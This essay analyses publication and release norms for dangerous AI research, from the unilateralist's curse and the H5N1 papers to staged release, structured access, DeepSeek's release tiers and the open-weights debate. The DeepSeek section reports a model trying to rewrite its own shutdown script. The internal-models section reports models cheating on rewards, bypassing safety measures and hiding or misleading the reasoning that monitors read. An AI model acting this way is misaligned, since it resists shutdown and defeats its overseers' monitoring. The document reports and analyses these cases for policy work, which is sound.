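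The curse also applies when any one group can veto publication. Suppose the finding is beneficial and each of the ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one group blocks it is then about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution.

If any one of ten groups can publish a finding alone, a beneficial finding will almost never stay secret, because all ten would have to misjudge it. But one group's mistake is enough to release a harmful finding. Giving every group a veto almost always keeps harmful findings from getting out, but it lets one mistaken group block a beneficial one. A majority vote makes both mistakes rare, because most of the groups would have to be wrong.

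These results depend on the groups erring independently, but researchers in the same field read the same papers, use the same tests and often share the same hopes. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, voting would achieve nothing. For a case in between, suppose the whole field is overexcited 10% of the time, and each group then has a 60% chance of misjudging the harmful finding. The rest of the time the chance is about 4.4%, so each group still errs 10% of the time on average.

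| Chance of publishing a harmful finding | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any group can publish alone | 65% | 43% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.015% | 6.3% | 10% |

Shared excitement makes the curse milder but removes most of the advantage of voting. If the field is sometimes too fearful instead of too excited, the first row also gives the chance that vetoes will block a beneficial finding.

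If permanent optimism raised every group's chance of error from 10% to 20%, at least one would publish the harmful finding 89% of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out that shared pessimism could partly cancel the curse. The risk would still grow with the number of actors, however. If each group has a veto, shared pessimism makes the blocking worse.

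### Deferring to others, and its cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

The simplest approach is for the groups to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. But telling nine other groups about a dangerous finding may itself be the leak everyone wants to avoid, and people often still disagree even with the same facts.

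Researchers can also correct for the curse on their own. A researcher who wants to publish when nobody else has should ask what the others may have noticed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for a case where the true value of publishing and the errors in people's estimates of it both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should publish only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations reliably.

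*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful and stresses that the curse affects only people who naively follow their own judgement. Suppose 15 researchers could each publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each judges it correctly 75% of the time. If they all follow their own judgement and the paper is bad, someone publishes it 99% of the time. A rational researcher notices that their decision matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which suggests that the others saw a problem. But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, silence would no longer suggest a problem. In the stable solution, each researcher who judges the paper good publishes it with a probability of about 15%. A bad paper is then published a little over 40% of the time instead of 99%, and a good one stays unpublished a little under 20% of the time. A majority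 vote would do better still, giving the wrong answer less than 2% of the time.

The third remedy is for researchers to defer to others in action while keeping their own beliefs. Even letting the tallest researcher decide would remove the curse, although it would not correct that person's errors. More realistically, researchers could follow existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each could choose to publish only if they expect most of the others would agree to publication.

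It is unclear who should vote. If only those able to publish can vote, the vote excludes people the finding might harm and scientists who avoided the field because they thought it dangerous. But outsiders cannot judge a secret finding without learning it. The 2013 paper suggests that the experts could ask themselves what outsiders would decide if they knew about it, but this relies on the experts to imagine other people's objections fairly.

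The main objection to deference is that it can silence someone who is right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing. They reply that people may remember the dissenters who were right and forget the ones who did damage. They also suggest that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, which made a tendency to act alone useful then. They add that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the dissenters' side more firmly.

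The objection is strongest when the people who hold the information gain from keeping it quiet. The model is based on the assumption that everyone is trying to serve the common good, which is doubtful for officials hiding a failing war or a company hiding a fault in its product. An employee who finds that an AI model is unsafe should not need a majority of the company's managers to agree before warning anyone. Deference is more reasonable for technical details that would help an attacker, because the public rarely needs those details to hold anyone to account.

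### Scientists acting together

Biologists once created a common procedure where none existed. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California broadly agreed on the conditions under which the research should continue.

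Asilomar shows that scientists can restrain themselves without a law, at least for some months. But the scientists there were deciding how to carry out experiments, not whether to publish the results. They also acted early, when few laboratories could do the work and companies had hardly begun to use it. AI researchers might show similar restraint with a new technique that only a few laboratories understand, but probably not with one that companies already sell.

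In 2003, the editors of a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. They did so after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons. The agreement was not legally binding, but it made it harder for an author to avoid a cautious editor by submitting the paper to another journal.

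### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person.

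Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on biological research that could be misused, what the journals should do. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to report the general result, so that health officials would know the virus could adapt to mammals, but to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

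The board could not order the journals to do anything, but both held the papers back because of its advice, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that about 40 flu researchers also began their own year-long moratorium.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts discussed unpublished data and the researchers clarified their findings. Both teams then revised their papers. The US government asked the board to reconsider, and its members met on March 29 and 30 to question the researchers, hear from health and security experts and receive a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

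NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The mutations described in the revised papers did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers did not offer an immediate way to cause harm. Knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. The majority also feared that other countries would stop sharing information about flu if the United States appeared to be withholding some. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper did enable misuse in the near term. They doubted that laboratory mutations would match those in nature, or that existing surveillance could detect a dangerous strain before it spread.

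The director of the National Institutes of Health and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*. Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government, and his paper appeared in *Science* in June. A Dutch court later upheld the licence requirement, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in 2015, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

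The papers appeared mainly because most of the board came to think them less dangerous and more useful than it had believed in December. That is a good reason to change a decision, and the delay gave the board time to get better information. But a third of the 18 people who heard the same evidence still disagreed, so sharing information did not remove the need for a vote.

The board also said that reviewers should identify dangerous research early, instead of waiting for a finished manuscript. It saw an urgent need for a secure way to give sensitive details only to people who could use them to protect the public. Without one, removing details from a paper also keeps them from the health officials who most need them.

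An advisory board for AI would have less influence because an AI laboratory can immediately post a paper on its own website. *Science* and *Nature* could hold back both bird flu papers because the researchers wanted to publish in those journals.

### Conferences and a professional coalition

AI researchers publish much of their work through conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to add a "broader impact statement" about how their work could help or harm society. For 2021 it replaced the separate statement with a checklist that covered societal impact along with reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. A checklist takes less effort and is easier to apply to thousands of papers, but an author can complete it without much thought.

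Conferences now ask for somewhat more than reflection. NeurIPS has a rule on safeguards, and security conferences have ethical requirements. But a rejection doesn't keep a paper from readers, since its authors can post it on arXiv before the conference decides.

Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, made six recommendations for better review in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asks individual researchers to report more in their papers, including the likely consequences of the work and how much computing power they used, and to make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. It asks research leaders to review consequences from the start of a project and to praise people who point out risks. It asks conferences and journals to consider in ordinary peer review how seriously authors have thought about consequences,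 and to set up a separate process, with experts from several fields, for papers that may be too dangerous to publish as they stand.

Keeping the last two tasks apart is the best idea of the six. If reviewers reject papers for describing serious dangers, other authors will understate the dangers of their work. Partnership on AI therefore wants reviewers to reward thorough discussion of the dangers, and other experts to judge how serious they are using more than the authors' account. It also suggests that authors focus on what their work adds to existing capabilities. It says more important papers need more discussion, but admits that this might lead authors to play down the importance of their results.

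Partnership on AI acknowledges that the recommendations have other drawbacks. Peer reviewers are already overworked, and a published list of possible misuses could give attackers ideas. A paper that has passed review may also seem safer than it is. These are reasons to keep ordinary review light and reserve experts' time for the few papers that might do serious harm.

Partnership on AI also encouraged AI researchers to consider a body like the NSABB, but was unsure how effective it would be, since nobody knows whether the journals would have removed the details if the board had not changed its mind. Partnership on AI noted that one national board would not be enough because AI research is global.

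### Proposals from 2026

Recent proposals would replace the choice between publishing and not publishing with several levels of access. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for safety research that includes a four-level "disclosure ladder" and a procedure for settling disputes about information hazards. The ladder is meant to reconcile openness with safety and commercial secrecy.

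Any such system makes it harder for outsiders to check research, and they already check too little of it. Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to refute its central claim. Ten papers are a very small sample, and only one person classified them, but the result suggests that if tiered disclosure lets authors withhold details from the public, somebody independent should see those details and test the claim.

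In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss AI systems that carry out research themselves. They argue that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for some risks, especially in biology, and that peer review and academic publishing need rethinking. In sensitive fields, they would give only verified researchers structured access to such systems. They cite Asilomar and the bird flu dispute as precedents for restricting the spread of research, but neither is a very good precedent, since Asilomar set conditions on experiments and the bird flu papers were eventually published.

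Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want to leave inquiry and publication free and control what happens afterwards. They are concerned about military use of AI and surveillance. They propose committees with formal power to stop the transfer or deployment of research when it poses a credible risk of a kind defined in advance. Researchers could appeal, and people from affected communities would have as much say as technical experts. Conferences and online repositories could require disclosure and attach conditions of use to what they distribute.

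They argue that ethics statements can make things worse by letting institutions discuss a decision instead of changing it. This is a fair criticism of a checklist that never leads anyone to withhold anything. Their case for vetoes is weaker. They support it with a mathematical model that assumes a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable, so the model can't show that a real committee would succeed. Conditions of use are also hard to enforce on a paper. A repository can withhold code from anyone who rejects its terms, but nobody can stop a reader from using an idea. And if several committees each held a veto, they would block many useful projects by mistake, as the ten groups do in the mirror case.

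### When the research happens inside companies

Companies do most frontier AI research, and their scientists submit to conferences only what the companies allow. Peer reviewers can ask for changes to those papers, but they never see the methods a company keeps secret and have no say over its products. Reviewers might stop a university student from publishing a mildly risky attack while a company releases a far more capable model without asking them.

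Many companies review research internally before publishing it. Partnership on AI noted in 2021 that companies rarely disclosed how they did this, so outsiders could not tell how much weight a company gave to harm. Companies have commercial reasons to publish, since papers attract staff and attention, but also to withhold research. On its web page about publication norms, Partnership on AI warns that a company may present secrecy as responsibility when its real aim is to protect intellectual property. Internal review can also block too many useful papers if any one department can stop publication. If the legal, security, product and communications departments each have this power, and each independently and wrongly objects to 10% of useful papers, about 34% of useful papers never appear.

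The same page lists ways a company's caution can fail when others do not share it. A competitor may launch a similar system while the careful company is still working on safeguards. A conference that requires all data to be public may reject a team's paper because the team withheld its data for safety. Companies and conferences could fix the second problem fairly easily by agreeing on what data authors may withhold and who will check the withheld data. The first problem is harder to fix because it requires competitors to wait.

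Peer review can therefore work for papers, particularly when the dangerous part is code or technical detail that authors can remove, but it can't govern frontier research as a whole, which would require reviewers with access to the companies' internal work. Partnership on AI has suggested a pool of outside experts, bound by non-disclosure agreements, whom companies could consult on difficult cases. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, and they could also do this work.

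The numbers above are a reason for such reviewers to vote instead of each holding a veto. They should not all come from a few laboratories with the same outlook, because shared mistakes remove most of the benefit of voting. They also need to see the research early, as the NSABB concluded, and to answer by a fixed date so that a slow review does not become a refusal. If a company can ignore their advice, they should at least be free to say publicly that it did. Otherwise, the company could present the review as an endorsement.

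## Ways of sharing less, and what they cost

Reviewers who consider full publication too dangerous can still recommend limited sharing. A developer can release a model in steps, keep it on its own computers, set conditions for posting the weights, or publish a result without the method. Each measure keeps something from people who might misuse it, but also from people who would check it, build on it or compete with its maker.

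### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2, the text generator it had at first held back, in four sizes over nine months of 2019. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, and versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the intervals left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also let four outside research groups examine the full-size model before its release.

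Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full model. But a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

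OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95% of the largest model's text, and judged this too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose a program wrote 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a website, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the posts written by people. It would catch 950 machine-written posts and flag 4,950 human ones, so about five of every six flagged posts would be human. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. If the detector were 99.9% accurate on both human and machine-written posts, it would catch 999 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 99 human ones.

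The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also chose staged release, and the startup AI21 Labs released its model only in a size that was already public. But by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

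At the end of the staged release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It admitted that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such a model without its help. The result is hard to interpret, because the delay may have prevented misuse or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. That is a reasonable defence, since the public waited only a few months for the largest model.

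Staged release works only if developers can predict from the smaller model what the larger one will do, and if misuse comes to light before the next stage. It fails if ability jumps between two sizes or if attackers take a year to prepare. Comparing each stage only with the one before can also understate the total change. The last step added 0.19 points to GPT-2's credibility score, but the last two steps together added 0.84. Developers can also stage the form of access instead of model size. Moonshot sold access to K3 for ten days before it posted the weights, though ten days is too short to learn much about misuse.

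### Structured access

Staged release eventually lets everyone download the weights. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that structured access could instead give the public a model's safe capabilities without the dangerous ones, as long as users could not get around the restrictions by altering or copying the model.

Being able to close accounts matters as much as being able to refuse requests. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get a dangerous answer, and each attempt is independent. Someone who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, and the attacker needs twenty accounts to get back to 63%. Checking customers' identities makes those accounts harder to get. These measures don't stop an attacker who has downloaded the weights, because they can run the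 model without the filter or an account.

In 2026 Anthropic offered one model in two forms. Selected partners can use Claude Mythos, while the public gets Claude Fable, the same model with safeguards. According to The Next Web, a programme called Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of Anthropic's cyber models to find and fix security flaws, without giving them the weights. The aim is to give defenders time to act first, as when someone tells a software maker about a flaw before publishing it.

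The partners may not have much time. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the leading open-weight models are only months behind in cyber capabilities, so attackers will soon be able to download something comparable to what the partners have now. Before then, the partners have to find the flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed, which is often the slowest part.

Anthropic also has to choose the partners, so a private company decides whose systems get protection first. A large bank is easy to vet, but the volunteers who maintain a small program that thousands of hospitals use may never apply. Access also depends on governments, and a US export order of June 2026 covered both Mythos and Fable.

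Structured access fails completely if someone steals the weights, and partly if customers copy the model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that distillation cannot give China abilities equal to those of the United States but can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones.

Hosted access also limits outside researchers. They can query a model, but they usually cannot examine its inner workings or test it with its filters off, and the developer can change the model in the middle of their experiment. Developers could ease these limits by giving trusted researchers deeper access, which is also a form of structured access, but they would still choose the researchers.

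### Conditions for posting the weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that posts the weights of its models, published conditions for future releases on December 3, 2026. In its *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, the company commits to open weights but no longer treats every model as suitable for download. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval to offer a model online does not count as approval to post its weights.

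DeepSeek will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It will compare the model in each area with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and place it in one of three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company classifies each area separately, so one dangerous skill can subject a model to strict conditions even if its overall score is mediocre.

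| Tier | Where the model stands in a risk area | Conditions for posting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", protective measures, tests without guardrails, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin below the red lines |

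The most useful part of Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the test without guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned this outside evaluation but could not revise or veto the findings. The model on DeepSeek's website runs with filters on the company's servers, and these filters do not come with the weights. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. A tester who could use only the filtered service would have seen the lower figure.

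However, anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, as well as turn off the outer filters. A convincing test would therefore include an attempt at retraining.

Because a model's level depends on how it compares with other models, the conditions can loosen without anyone having decided to loosen them. Suppose experts could score cyber risk, and the strongest open-weight model scored 60 and the leading closed one 80. DeepSeek's new model scores 65, which puts it in L2, and the company posts it after extra checks. The next model scores 64 and is only L1, because the strongest open-weight model now scores 65. If competitors' closed models meanwhile reach 95, a model scoring 85 drops from L3 to L2, although it is as dangerous as before.

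DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. Its red lines do not depend on the latest competitor in the same way, and 程 (2026) writes in a fuller account of the policy, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, that the company will record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. But the analysis against red lines is mandatory only from L2 upwards, so the shifting comparison still determines which models are exempt from it.

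The policy also leaves much to the company's judgement. It sets no fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, and doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek requires the staff who evaluate safety to be independent of the staff who manage releases, which should help, but both groups work for a company that wants people to use its models.

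The policy is still a considerable change. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* had criticized the company over the safety testing of an earlier model, V3.2, while granting that V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous. It cited Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be able to make sexual images of children. Its distributors eventually withdrew the model, but copies still circulate. A rule that makes a company look for such abilities before release is worth having even if the company applies it imperfectly.

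Developers may also be able to make the weights safer. Hedlin hopes for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models and to build in guardrails that users cannot easily remove. Anthropic mentions promising research of this kind with the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies". If such methods work, a developer could release a model's weights but withhold its most dangerous abilities.

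### Withheld methods

Laboratories have also become more secretive about how they make their models. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company had also become reluctant to publish papers that made its Gemini model look bad. DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

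*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on what they disclose about their main models, found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Some criteria had changed, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. Even developers that post weights often withhold this information, as Moonshot did with K3.

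Partnership on AI worries that companies may present commercial secrecy as responsibility. Outsiders can't easily tell when this is happening, because withholding a training method keeps it from both reckless developers and careful competitors. They can test the motive by looking at what the company does when caution and profit conflict. Delaying a profitable product or publishing an embarrassing safety result is much better evidence of responsibility than withholding a paper that would help a rival.

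METR, the outside evaluator that found Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, ran into this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The finding concerned well-specified tasks and drew on internal company data, and METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers.

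The reason for the redaction is plausible, because evidence that AI speeds up research may also show which uses of AI speed it up most, and a competitor could copy them. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace, so it would be strange for the company to publish instructions for going faster. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers who can't see the evidence can't judge how much of it needed protection.

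The missing evidence matters because METR and Anthropic have described the acceleration with different emphases, and outsiders cannot check which account fits the evidence better. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On November 10, in a filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

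METR's access was still far better than none, since it let an outsider contradict the company in public. Evaluators could also say whether they think each important redaction is justified. They could do this without revealing what was redacted, and readers would no longer have to rely on the company's word alone.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a model to itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

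The employees worried about control as well as misuse. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety measures. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide the written reasoning that monitors rely on, or make it misleading.

The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models. A company may also benefit from rumours that its product is too powerful to sell. But the same employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and reports of that fear are unlikely to improve a company's image. Staff were already concerned before the report. The programmer Simon Willison noted that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Six days after the report in Axios, Amodei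 wrote in his second essay on pacing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. This is right, and the industry's record supports it. Mills attributes some of the most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, to unreleased models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites the same incident as evidence against a "walled garden" approach, since the incident did not involve open weights.

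Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it, but employees can still misuse it and thieves can steal it. Keeping it internal also does little if the developer cannot control the model. Such a model may be more dangerous inside the company than outside, because staff may give it access to valuable code, large amounts of computing power and the training of its successors. If the employees are right about control, whether to train the model and what precautions to take while using it matter more than whether to release it.

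Internal use also gives the company advantages that nobody else has. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. A company can share such results without sharing the model. This works well for mathematics, because outsiders can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, but badly for claims that the model is safe, which they can check only by examining the model. The company also chooses which problems the model works on, so work on a disease that nobody there is interested in may be delayed.

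### Approval before release

Governments could impose some of these limits by law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI as of December 4, 2026, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

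Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

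Requiring approval before release shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which matters most for open-weight models. It also reduces competitive pressure, since a company that waits to finish its tests no longer loses customers to one that skips them.

But a rule that applies only to release would miss the models that worried Mills's sources. It could even encourage a company to keep its best models to itself, since those would need no approval. The SAFE AI Act deals with this problem better than an approval requirement alone, because evaluators inside the company could examine unreleased models too. Liability could also cover harm from an unreleased model, as long as somebody can trace the harm to the model and the company can pay.

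Regulators may approve a dangerous model because they lack the skill or time to test it properly, or refuse a useful one because they fear blame, which also makes nuclear regulators strict. Requiring them to decide by a fixed deadline and publish their reasons would help, but automatic approval after the deadline would favour developers who submit a great deal of material late.

Approval also places a larger relative burden on small developers. If the tests and paperwork cost $5 million, they add 1% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to develop and 50% to that of a model that took $10 million. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Exempting less capable models, which Anthropic supports,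 would remove most of this burden. But a fixed threshold will eventually cover small developers as well, as ordinary models improve, and a threshold that rises with the frontier will end up exempting dangerous models.

### The case for open weights

In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, the US government considered measures against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies responded with an open letter urging the government not to restrict the technology. Two days before the letter's date, Axios had described OpenAI as united with Anthropic against open models, so a company's position on this question can be hard to determine.

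The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to open-source software. Programmers who shared their code produced software that now supports most of the internet and many US military systems, although many people in the 1980s believed that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. The signatories argue that open weights similarly widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also say that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

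The comparison with open-source software works well for competition and control. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep patients' records there, and no supplier can withdraw the model or raise its price. Researchers who don't work for an AI company can examine the model's internals and use them for safety research. The comparison is weaker for safety, because users of open-source software can read the code and fix a flaw, whereas nobody can yet reliably find and remove a dangerous ability in a model's billions of weights.

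Open weights only partly reduce the concentration of power. People who download a model can use it without the developer's permission, but they usually can't afford to train the next one. Open weights do limit what the developer can charge. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can host such a model, and that competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. If companies keep their best models private, a few executives control both the most capable systems and their price. But open weights also give some power to criminals.

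Amodei did not sign the letter, but he replied on Anthropic's behalf that the company had "never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his two main fears.

One of Amodei's fears is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that whether the model has open weights is irrelevant to this, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights make these attacks harder to prevent, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

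Anthropic wants to keep powerful chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than impose a ban. Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. But he thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology. An attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while organizing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted such questions settled by testing before release.

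Critics suspected a commercial motive. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the companies missing from the letter were "far more interesting" than those that had signed it. Anthropic does gain if customers cannot get a comparable model for free, but Lee's company and Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, have opposing interests. Amodei denied that protecting American companies from competition had ever been his goal. A commercial motive is a reason to check a company's evidence closely and to prefer tests that it doesn't run itself, but it does not show that the company's argument is wrong.

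Mishcon de Reya makes two other objections. It finds AI companies' complaint about others taking their outputs without permission hard to understand, because those companies have faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It also argues that a company selling models to the US government and military objects only to the wrong state having the capability, which may be sound American policy "but it is not a safety argument". This second objection applies to Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments but not to his fear of biological attacks, which would be just as bad if the attacker used an American model. People living under authoritarian governments might also well consider repression a matter of safety.

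Hedlin's proposal aims to keep the benefits of open weights while limiting the risk. The US government would promise American developers tens of billions of dollars for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. The developers could also buy the right to train on the outputs of the best closed models. The payments would reward caution, but the result would depend on how well the government could define and test safety.

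The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. In return, the laboratories would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are currently voluntary and irregular, and the leading laboratories do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

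A long enough delay in the release schedule could address much of the worry about marginal risk. As long as open-weight models lag the frontier by less than a year in cyber capabilities, a company that releases a year-old model adds little to what attackers can already download. The delay might have to be much longer for biology, and the independent evaluators might have to refuse the release of some models altogether.

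## Why shared methods cannot be kept within borders

Safety tests and release delays bind only developers who accept them or whose governments impose them. What these developers hold back can still reach a laboratory abroad, sometimes without anyone deciding to share it.

| Channel | What reaches the other country | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Ideas, measurements and evidence that a method works | Delaying or withholding the paper |
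| Code | A working version of the method | Giving it only to vetted users |
| Downloaded weights | The finished model | Not posting them; almost nothing afterwards |
| Researchers who change employers | Know-how, including what failed | Better pay, contracts, visa rules |
| Theft | Weights, code and unpublished methods | Security |
| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | Checking customers, limiting use, closing accounts |
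| Independent rediscovery | Nothing, except perhaps the news that something is possible | A shortage of skilled people or computing power |

Export controls apply to some of these channels, but a developer can do a good deal about several of them without any law.

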